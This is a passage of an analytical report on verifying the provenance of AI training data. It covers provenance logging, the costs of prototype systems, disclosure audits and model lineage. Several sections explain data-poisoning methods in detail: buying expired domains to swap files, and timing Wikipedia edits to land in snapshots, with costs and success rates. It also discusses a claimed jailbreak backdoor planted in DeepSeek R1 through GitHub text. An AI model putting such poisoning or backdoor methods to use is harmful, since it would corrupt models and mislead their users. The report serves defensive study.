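The gate first checks the file format and blocks unsafe ways of loading the file. It then verifies any signatures and provenance records and scans for malicious code. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor the software as it runs. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the file and logs the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run in isolation shows unexpected network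 traffic, the gate blocks the model.

The four-page paper contains no measurements, only a plan to test the gate's speed, its false alarms on clean files and its coverage of known attacks. Coverage would be the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires, but a rule can fire without stopping the attack. The gate would do little to stop poisoned training data whose claims are complete and properly signed, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks can miss backdoors.

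### The record for a single document

Suppose a gardener publishes a page about pruning apple trees at orchard.example, and a developer keeps a full record of it. The letters below stand for hashes. Each entry would also carry a signature and the hash of the entry before it.

| Stage | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Capture | Address; 4 March 2026, 10:15:22 UTC; archive file and position; page A |
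| Extraction | Input A; tool, version and settings; output text B, 6,000 bytes |
| Filtering | Input B; hashes of the filter code, classifier and blocklist; quality score 0.81; keep |
| Duplicate removal | Input B; near-copies C and D at two other addresses; matching rule; keep B, drop C and D |
| Rewriting | Input B; model, prompt, settings and seed; output text E |
| Mixing | Two copies of B and one of E |
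| Packing | Tokeniser hash; first copy of B fills the last 800 places of sequence 48,113 and the first 700 of sequence 48,114 |
| Training | Sequence 48,113 at step 20,417; sequence 48,114 at step 91,305 |

The link first weakens at extraction. The tool may remove the gardener's name and copyright notice along with the menus, and nobody can recover A from B. An investigator needs the original page and the same version of the tool to confirm that B came from A. Without them, the investigator has to trust whoever signed the entry.

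The filtering entry is reliable only if it lists everything that affected the result. Suppose the filter also reads a list of banned phrases that nobody recorded. An engineer could change the list, and the record would still appear to describe the current data. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), which replayed 714 public data pipelines, warns that a missed dependency leaves a decision resting "on a result for a different computation".

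Duplicate removal keeps page B and drops pages C and D, though any of the three could be the original. Even if the developer records all three addresses, an investigator cannot confirm that C and D resembled B unless the developer also keeps their text.

Rewriting weakens the link most. E may share no sentences with B, and a mistake in E could have come from the gardener or from the rewriting model. Running the model again may produce different words because of the same rounding effects that make training hard to repeat. If the developer used another company's model over the internet, it may not have the weights and may be unable to rerun the model after the company withdraws it. Banerjee and Aarne consider it critical to record which model wrote each synthetic example, because a model can pass on hidden traits through text that appears harmless.

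Packing cuts the article in two and puts each part beside text by other people. The first 7,392 tokens of sequence 48,113 come from other documents, so a hash of that sequence covers several sources. *Sentry* (2025), which presents a faster way to sign data and models, notes that shuffling can likewise mix several suppliers' data in one batch. The developer can still identify the gardener's words if it keeps the table of positions.

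A complete record would take fairly little storage. At 500 bytes per document, with details such as tool versions stored once per job, records for the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web data would take about 4.9 terabytes. Keeping the addresses of the roughly 29 billion copies that its developers removed would take another 2.9 terabytes, at 100 bytes each. The total is about a third of the size of the final training mix.

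### The cost of recording every training step

The record above ends at the training step that used the text. To show how the text affected the model, a developer would also have to record how the weights changed. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that full provenance might mean saving, at each step, some or all of the weights, gradients, optimiser state, settings, loss, random seeds and training batch. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks, but do not estimate their size.

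A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in batches of 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, takes about 1.4 million steps to train. In a common setup, each weight and each gradient takes 2 bytes. The optimiser, which computes how far to move each weight, also stores two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight, at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per weight, so the training state at each step takes up 112 gigabytes.

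| Record | Approximate size for the whole run |
|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and optimiser state at every step | 158 petabytes |
| Weights alone at every step | 20 petabytes |
| Optimiser state, including precise weights, every 1,000 steps | 118 terabytes |
| Training data, as tokens | 24 terabytes |
| Order in which the program read the sequences | 6 gigabytes |
| One random seed per step | 11 megabytes |

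The weights and their accompanying numbers take up nearly all the storage. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, along with the data, its order and the seeds, needs about 142 terabytes, less than a thousandth of what the full record requires. The sequence order and seeds are so small that there is little reason not to keep them.

The saving makes it harder to examine a particular step, because an investigator must start from the last checkpoint and rerun up to 1,000 steps, or 0.07% of the run. Unless the run is exactly reproducible, this only approximates the missing weights. Signing checkpoints also takes time. Ordinary tools first copy the weights from the graphics chip to the main processor, and *Sentry* avoids this delay by computing the hashes on the graphics chip.

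*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to record every training step without storing the weights. At each update, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions and hashes the result, which gives a short fingerprint of the model. It also hashes the data. For 1% of updates, chosen unpredictably, it immediately repeats the calculation to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. The old weights are still in memory at that point, so they don't have to be stored.

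This is a large advance on Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests, which missed added data. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system caught added, removed and substituted text almost every time, at amounts known to be enough to poison a model. However, they spread the altered text evenly through training, which makes it easier to catch. Checking 1% of updates would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 undeclared documents if an attacker put each in a separate update, but only a 1% chance if all 250 went into a single update.

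Their record also lets an outsider search for a passage. It contains a hash for nearly every run of tokens of a chosen length, so a matching hash shows that the passage was in the declared data, and the lack of a match shows that this exact wording was not. At 8 bytes each, the hashes for 5.9 trillion tokens would take up about 47 terabytes, twice the size of the data. The software therefore sends the record during training to the checker, which can process it without storing it all.

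### What the prototypes cost to run

The slowdown depends mostly on how often a system records something.

| System | What it records | Test | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | Inputs, settings, environment and outputs, once per job | Small training jobs on one consumer graphics card | 0.35–0.39 seconds per job |
| Atlas (2025) | Each change to data or model, signed in protected hardware | Fine-tuning BERT and a BGE reranker | Under 8% more training time |
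| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Weights and data at every update | Language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

AIBoMGen is a training service that produces a signed CycloneDX bill of materials for every job. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran jobs that took from 13 seconds to nearly four minutes. Producing the bill took about the same time for every job, so it added 3% to the shortest and less than 0.2% to the longest. These figures would not hold for a large language model, whose training data takes far longer to hash. To keep its records trustworthy, the service bars users from running their own code and supports only a few approved types of TensorFlow job, which would rule out most research at an AI company.

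In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) run the pipeline inside Intel's TDX, a protected area of the processor. A companion program records each dataset, checkpoint and setting in C2PA's format, signs the record and sends it to a log built on Sigstore's. Caching earlier results cut the time needed to check the records by up to half. The 8% figure is an upper limit from tests they call preliminary, and they don't give separate timings for the two models. The protection covered the processor but not the graphics chips, which do most of the computation in training large models.

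An 8% slowdown would add almost five days to a 60-day training run, and a 19% slowdown more than eleven. A company would notice either delay, but neither is prohibitive. Nobody has published a test on a cluster of many thousands of chips, so it is unclear whether the percentages would hold at that scale.

### An insider who supplies false inputs

These prototypes show that developers can keep detailed records with tolerable overhead, and that the records reveal many later changes. The records are much weaker evidence when someone inside the company controls what the recording software receives.

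Suppose an employee with access to the stored web pages replaces the gardener's page with a poisoned version before extraction. The extraction tool hashes the poisoned file and signs a record of it, and every later entry matches that record. An in-toto check finds that the right people ran the right steps in the right order. A SLSA Level 3 service also passes the job, since the employee never needed the signing key. Atlas would produce a genuine hardware signature for the processing of the poisoned page, and Liu and Sharma's system would correctly report that the model trained on the declared data.

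No published test of these systems includes this attack. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that poisoned data in a valid format will get past their system. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that their log would reveal undeclared inputs, but they do not test this. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a small model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but failed. However, their working version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy or imitate it. Someone who could might forge the whole record. They describe a stronger version based on cryptographic proofs, but chose the disguised program for speed.

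The best defence against a false input is a copy that the insider cannot alter. If the gardener's page came from Common Crawl, the developer can compare its hash with the one in the public index and discover the swap. This won't work for data that never existed outside the company, such as training examples that the employee was hired to write.

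## What dataset audits and reported incidents show

The prototypes in the previous section show what records developers could keep, but the records people actually keep are much worse. An auditor can measure the error rate by comparing the records for a group of datasets with their original sources. Tampering is harder to count because a case becomes public only if somebody notices it, so a list of known incidents is little help in estimating how many attacks went unnoticed.

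### Missing and mistaken licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has carried out some of the largest public audits of training data. Its first, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 1,858 text datasets in 44 fine-tuning collections, which experts chose for their popularity. With some help from software, annotators recorded each dataset's identity, contents and origin, and traced its licence back to the dataset's creators.

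Licences are a good test of record-keeping because an auditor can often compare the recorded licence with the original. The audit found that, on popular hosting sites, licences were missing for more than 70% of the datasets and the error rate was more than 50%.

A wrong licence usually means that somebody guessed or copied the wrong line from another page, and is rarely a sign of an attack. But a licence is one of the easiest fields to check, since the creator's choice is often available online. If so many people get it wrong, there is little reason to trust fields that are harder to check, such as who wrote the text. The rates come from popular datasets, which more people have had a chance to correct, so they may not hold for obscure ones.

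The Initiative's 2024 audit *Consent in Crisis* examined whether website owners allow crawlers to collect their pages. It covered 14,000 web domains that feed three large text datasets (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), and reviewed each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, where the owner lists pages crawlers should not collect. Within about a year, new robots.txt rules had restricted roughly 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

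C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, before many of these restrictions appeared. To establish later whether a page's owner allowed crawling on the day of capture, a developer needs a copy of the site's rules from that day as well as the page's address.

Later in 2024, the Initiative extended its work to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap*, which covered nearly 4,000 datasets from 67 countries. Fewer than a third of the datasets themselves had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with a restriction on commercial use. For example, a researcher might gather clips from YouTube, by then a leading source of such data, and release the collection under a permissive licence that the makers of the clips never agreed to. The licence field would correctly state the researcher's choice but mislead anyone who relied on it. To catch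 this, an auditor has to trace the dataset back to each clip.

### What developers now disclose

The EU and California both require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that releases a general-purpose model in Europe must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form. It has sections on general information, data sources and data processing, including the removal of illegal content. The section on sources separates public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and other data.

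The EU's duty to publish summaries of training data took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, with only a very brief description of its training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

In January 2026, for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for all public summaries of training content. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

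The grades for these documents come from 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. Each check is scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. The weighted averages give each document one grade for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, which depends on whether readers can find and understand the information. Phi-4's document earned a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

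Many more developers published summaries as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, 64 of them with grades.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
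|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | B and C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ to C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ to D | C to F |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Only 15 of the 64 earned a B or better for transparency, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta. The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none, 14 of them from Google. That list is preliminary, partly because developers may be allowed to use a base model's summary for its variants.

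The graders read the documents but had no access to the data, so a developer could earn high grades for a clear and complete description that was false. Bria earned good grades partly because it uses only licensed data, for which the form requires relatively little information. In the January study, one person scored each document and a second person checked the scores, so the study did not measure how closely two people scoring separately would agree.

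Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that EU officials had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and had contacted developers without a published summary. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

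California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). LawAI explains that these include the data's general sources, its approximate size and how it serves the system's purpose. The law also covers data used for fine-tuning and testing.

California's statute asks developers for a "high-level" summary of their training data, and the early filings have given little detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad, with little about particular datasets. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Ads, YouTube and Gemini. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the early filings and concluded that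 none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

xAI sued to block the law instead. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed on appeal, which argues that such laws can break the hold that large technology companies have on information about their systems. xAI asked the appeals court on 18 November to overturn the judge's refusal, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

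### Why a summary by source is not a provenance record

A full provenance record documents the gardener's page about apple trees at every stage, but a public summary would cover it only with a phrase such as "web pages from Common Crawl". The AI Accountability Lab found that most developers who name Common Crawl do not give the version. Since a training set can draw on a hundred or more crawls, the name alone barely narrows the search.

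The template also has a field for the websites that a developer's own crawler visits. As of August, the lab had found no developer that listed them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of users' comments, but the lab found no information in Anthropic's summary about the domains the company had scraped. Mistral and some other companies had also not named their crawlers, which makes the crawlers harder for site owners to block.

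Even a thorough summary of a training set would do little to expose tampering. If an intruder replaced 250 web pages with poisoned versions of about the same length, the sources, dates, languages and approximate size would stay the same, so the summary would still be accurate. The dataset's Merkle root would change, but the summary does not identify the exact files, so an auditor has nothing to compare them with.

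It may not be clear which model a summary covers. Google groups several models in one document even where their training differed. Some developers also use noncommittal wording. Anthropic gives a date up to which "some" data was collected. Microsoft states that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether the filter ever ran on the data for a particular model.

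The EU's AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It does not require a provenance record. Companies also want to keep their choice of data from competitors. But a developer could add each dataset's root to its summary without revealing any documents, and a regulator who later obtained the files could check them against that root.

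### Models built from other models

A model can also inherit training data through another model. A developer may start from weights that another company trained, or use that company's model to write synthetic data. Outsiders then need to know the model's lineage, meaning which earlier models went into it and how. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on a Chinese model, Kimi 2.5. It also warns that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy.

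Governments and buyers often sort models by the publisher's country. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cisco and the company VAIL, shows what this label leaves out in the case of Nemotron, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 started from weights in Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA discloses this in its documentation, but a buyer who checked only the publisher's country would classify all 46 as American.

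Chang and colleagues then tested whether the connection was still detectable in the finished models. Cisco's method compares the models' weights, while VAIL's runs each model on the same fixed input and compares numbers derived from the output. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its closest neighbours were Qwen models, using the nearest 15 of 184 catalogued models for Cisco's method and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's.

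Qwen models made up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue, so they should make up about the same share of the neighbours of a model with no special connection to Qwen. For Nemotron models built on Qwen, the share was 28.1%, or 1.89 times as high.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours by weights (12.0% of catalogue) | Qwen share of neighbours by behaviour (14.9% of catalogue) |
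|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation suggests. When the researchers randomly shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, an ordering this strong almost never appeared. When models were compared by behaviour, Google's, which have no documented Qwen weights, had exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours, and Meta's had a far smaller share.

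Despite these averages, the two groups overlapped a lot. When models were compared by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. When they were compared by behaviour, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. A buyer could not use these shares alone to tell whether a particular model came from Qwen. Several models also belonged to the same series, so they were not really independent examples.

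The study also relied on public documentation to sort the models. It therefore shows that fingerprints tend to agree with ancestry a developer has disclosed, but does not test whether they would reveal ancestry a developer had concealed. Cisco's blog post about the research goes further and concludes that a model's publisher and country do not reliably predict its lineage. That is true of Nemotron, but the best evidence is NVIDIA's documentation.

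The middle row of the table may matter most for training data. Models built on NVIDIA's own weights were no closer to Qwen than expected when compared by weights, but somewhat closer when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to produce synthetic data. Chang and colleagues suggest the resemblance may have come from this Qwen-generated text, though they could not rule out chance or differences between the two catalogues. If the text is the cause, even a perfect record of where a model's weights came from would omit part of what the model inherited.

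A country label can also be too broad because it covers different risks. Running Qwen on a company's own servers does not by itself give Alibaba access to users' data. To judge the risk of remote access, a buyer needs to know who hosts and updates the model, while judging the risk of inherited backdoors requires information about the weights and training data.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

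LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B in March 2022. The dataset is an index of about 5.85 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl. The images stayed on other people's servers. Developers used parts of the index to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of LAION's links led to images of child sexual abuse. He used the safety scores in LAION's metadata to find likely cases, then had the linked images checked with PhotoDNA, which recognises known abuse images even after small edits. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

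LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. Because LAION had kept a link for every image, its partners could search the index without collecting billions of pictures, and LAION could remove only the matching entries.

The record was much weaker as evidence of what the dataset had contained. Many links had stopped working by the time of the search, so Thiel could not check their images, and the true number was probably higher. The image at a link can also change, since the site's owner can replace it, as can anyone who buys the domain after it expires.

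The index had been public for about 21 months before Thiel's report. LAION could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and deleting links did not change models already trained on the images. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures.

Outside auditors find problems mostly in public datasets because those are the only ones they can examine. A company that built a private dataset from the same crawls could easily have collected some of the same images, and no outsider could have checked. The audit findings therefore don't show that LAION was unusually careless.

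### The list of books in the Anthropic case

Three authors sued Anthropic in California in August 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million copies from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, as well as Books3, a dataset of about 196,000 pirated books.

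The case then depended on working out which books these were and who owned them. The two libraries came with catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers, and Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose qualifying work was in those libraries. He did not allow this for Books3, whose files were harder to match to particular works and owners.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of pirated books. Judge William Alsup at first withheld approval, partly because the list of works was unfinished. The completed list had 482,460 works, or about $3,100 per work before fees. It was far shorter than the list of files because the parties removed duplicates and left out works without a book number or a timely US copyright registration.

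Catalogues kept by pirates helped divide Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement among authors and publishers because they identified the books, even though they could not show that anyone had permission to share them. The settlement excluded authors whose books Anthropic had only from Books3.

The list shows what Anthropic downloaded, which may differ from what its models were trained on. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, so nobody needed to trace each book to a particular model. This partial record became available only because a court could order the company to produce it.

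### The account of poisoned code and DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne describe a case that, unlike those two, involved an attempt to change a model's behaviour. They state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories on GitHub. They say the text entered the model's training data and later allowed users to get around its safety training.

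Banerjee and Aarne's only citation for Pliny's success is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post that Pliny wrote with Marco Figueroa, and their report adds no separate confirmation. The account may still be true, but much of it has yet to be established.

Someone would first have to show that the text was online before DeepSeek collected its data. A repository's Git history helps, although people can set false dates on their own changes. A copy in an independent archive would be better evidence.

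Someone would then have to show that DeepSeek trained on the text. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot search that data for the files. Even if a crawler copied the text, the filters may have removed it.

Finally, the text would have to have caused the behaviour. Prompts that defeat one model's safety training often work on other models that were not trained on them, so a successful prompt is weak evidence of poisoning. A model with web search could also find the text while answering a question, without having been trained on it.

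Because R1's weights are public, researchers could test part of this without DeepSeek's help. They could run the model offline and compare its responses to phrases from the planted text with its responses to new phrases of the same kind, then repeat the test on a model whose training ended before Pliny posted anything. If only R1 responded differently to the planted phrases, that would be good evidence that it had learned them in training.

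The 250-document experiments make the attack plausible, but the experimenters knew exactly what was in their training data. In the R1 case, only DeepSeek might know. If it kept hashes of the files it collected, it could search for the ones from Pliny's repositories and say whether they reached the final training set. Without that check or an offline test, there is too little evidence to call this a confirmed case of data poisoning.

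## Why the origin of web text is hard to establish

If DeepSeek found Pliny's files in its training data, its records would show the web addresses they came from, but an address is weak evidence of origin. A stranger can buy a domain after its owner lets it lapse. Even if the original owner still controls the domain, the crawler's operator usually cannot prove to anyone else what the site sent.

### Buying expired domains

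*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how cheaply an outsider could take over part of a training set. It started with ten image collections that, like LAION-5B, exist only as lists of links to images on other people's sites. In split-view poisoning, as the paper calls it, an attacker changes the file at a listed address, so later users download something the list's maker never saw.

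The easiest way to do this is to buy an expired domain. The team used two data centres to look up every domain in each list, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then ranked the expired domains that were for sale by the number of images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a smaller LAION list. Older lists were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs, but 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022.

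People were still downloading these lists. The team bought six domains from each list, answered every request with an error message and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already used the method. The only match was a domain whose new owner was showing adverts.

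After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the ten collections began publishing a SHA-256 hash of every image. The team also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests. But hashes are useless if nobody checks them, and of the six most popular download scripts for each of PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, only one verified the hashes those collections already had. Three collections that came out after the paper's first version still had no hashes. No other group appears to have repeated the survey since 2023, so it is unclear what the same share would cost today.

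### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site. Instead, it publishes a full copy of the encyclopedia twice a month, and many developers train on these snapshots. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack that times malicious edits to be captured this way. They estimated how often it would succeed but made no edits themselves.

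Several programs copy the English articles in order of their ID numbers, which takes nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the start time, and the pace hardly varies from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker can predict when a program will reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot).

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article at 9:40, and the next begins at 2:00, the attacker should expect the article to be copied at about 11:40. Wikipedia does not publish when it copied each article, but the time must fall between the last edit that appears in the snapshot and the first edit that does not. Because the programs copy articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range further. The team could place the time to within 27 minutes on average, and most of its predictions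 for the next snapshot were right to within about half an hour.

An attacker must edit late enough that editors don't reverse the change before the snapshot, but early enough for the snapshot to include it. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. The team estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would reach the English snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

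The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a malicious edit reaches a Wikipedia snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison, which is how NSA presents it. Poisoning that share would require attackers to edit every article, and Carlini and colleagues expect account bans and limits on editing to prevent this. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would have to attempt about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, and somebody would probably notice. A patient attacker could improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch.

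Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper appeared. Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots, and the NSA's May 2025 guidance still described them as being taken at known times.

### Link lists, snapshots and open crawls

The NSA guidance treats these as separate cases and adds the open crawl, which is where most training text comes from.

| Kind of dataset | How an attacker gets in | Main defence | What the defence depends on |
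|---|---|---|---|
| Curated list of links, such as LAION-2B | Buys an expired domain and replaces the file | A hash of each file, checked at download | A clean copy from before the attack |
| Periodic snapshot, such as Wikipedia's | Edits a page just before the copy | Random order, or a delay for review | Editors who recognise bad edits |
| Open crawl, such as Common Crawl | Publishes or changes any page the crawler will visit | Agreement among many sites | Sites that got the content independently |

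Hashes work well for link lists because the curator has seen each file and can record its hash. But checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues obtained the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, as downloaded in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available.

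Most of these changes were probably innocent, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same objection to hash checks on LAION. NSA advises curators to download the files again periodically and review any that have changed, which would have meant reviewing 1.8 million images. Perceptual hashes would keep more of the data because they tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

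Hashing a snapshot does not protect against a bad edit that is already in it. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order so that attackers would not know when to act. Because editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, a bad edit made at an arbitrary time during a 24-hour copying period would have roughly a 10% chance of being live when its article was copied. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues found that editors had reversed about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. Neither method would catch an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader but is meant to influence a model.

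Common Crawl, an open crawl of the web, publishes hashes of its pages, but it computes them at capture, before anyone has vetted the content. Few websites have editors who review changes as Wikipedia's do. A large change to a page is not a reliable sign of tampering, because owners often rewrite their pages completely for ordinary reasons. Common Crawl distributes the stored pages themselves, so developers all receive the same text and avoid split-view poisoning after the crawl. An attacker has to act earlier, for example by buying an expired domain before the crawler's next visit.

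The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to examine web-crawled data avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists. Developers of large models will find this advice hard to follow because they get most of their text from the web. The NSA also acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data at this scale.

### What a crawler can prove about a page

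Browsers open secure pages using a protocol called TLS. The server first proves its identity by signing part of the opening exchange with a secret key, and the browser checks the signature against the site's certificate. The browser and server then agree on shared keys. Every piece of the page arrives with an authentication tag computed from those keys.

The visitor can trust the tag because only the server has the same keys, but the tag is not proof to anyone else, since the visitor could have computed a valid one for any text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that TLS does not digitally sign the data it carries. A saved copy of the entire session could prove at most that the crawler had connected to orchard.example, not that the site had sent the gardener's page about apple trees rather than something the crawler's operator made up.

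Researchers have tried to fill this gap with notarised sessions. In *DECO*, Zhang, Maram and Malvai (2019) showed how a user could prove to others that data came from a particular website, without special hardware or any change to the site. TLSNotary, an open-source project with the same aim, splits the session keys between the user and a verifier, so neither can forge the server's reply alone. This takes a lot of communication. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), the user had to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection began, and proving a 2-kilobyte reply took 3.6 seconds on fibre and 14.5 seconds on cable.

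TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster version that sends the encrypted traffic through the verifier, which records it but cannot read it. The visitor then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded traffic matches a genuine session with the site. This took 1.0 second on fibre. Longer pages normally take longer to prove, but TLSNotary (2026) found that proving time stops growing with page length if the visitor reveals the whole page. A crawler could do that, since it has no reason to hide a public page.

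*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had 2.14 billion pages and that crawls typically last about 13 days. The table applies TLSNotary's fibre timings to a crawl of this size, with one session per page.

| Method | Sessions running at any moment | Extra data uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys | About 6,800 | 64 petabytes |
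| Traffic through the verifier | About 1,900 | Little |

A large organisation could manage the faster method, but the software is not ready. In May 2026, PSE, the group behind TLSNotary, still listed a production-ready release as future work on its roadmap. Support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, was on hold.

Trust is a bigger obstacle than computing. A verifier who colludes with the crawler's operator can vouch for sessions that never took place. In the faster version, someone who hijacks the connection between the verifier and the website can also supply a fake page. An organisation trustworthy enough to relay two billion requests could more simply visit the pages itself and publish hashes of what it received. Notarised sessions make more sense for private data, such as a bank balance, which the verifier cannot otherwise see.

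Websites could also sign their own pages. Google's developer site web.dev describes signed exchanges, in which a site signs a request together with its response, so that anyone can check where the page came from, however it reached them. This would give crawlers the transferable proof they lack, with almost no extra work on their part. However, only browsers based on Chromium, such as Chrome and Edge, support the format, and support is shrinking. Cloudflare (2026), whose network delivers pages for many websites, disabled the feature in October 2025 and has since ended its support.

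Neither notarised sessions nor signed pages would have stopped split-view poisoning, because TLS authenticates whoever currently controls a domain, even if it has changed hands. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid security certificates for the expired domains they bought.

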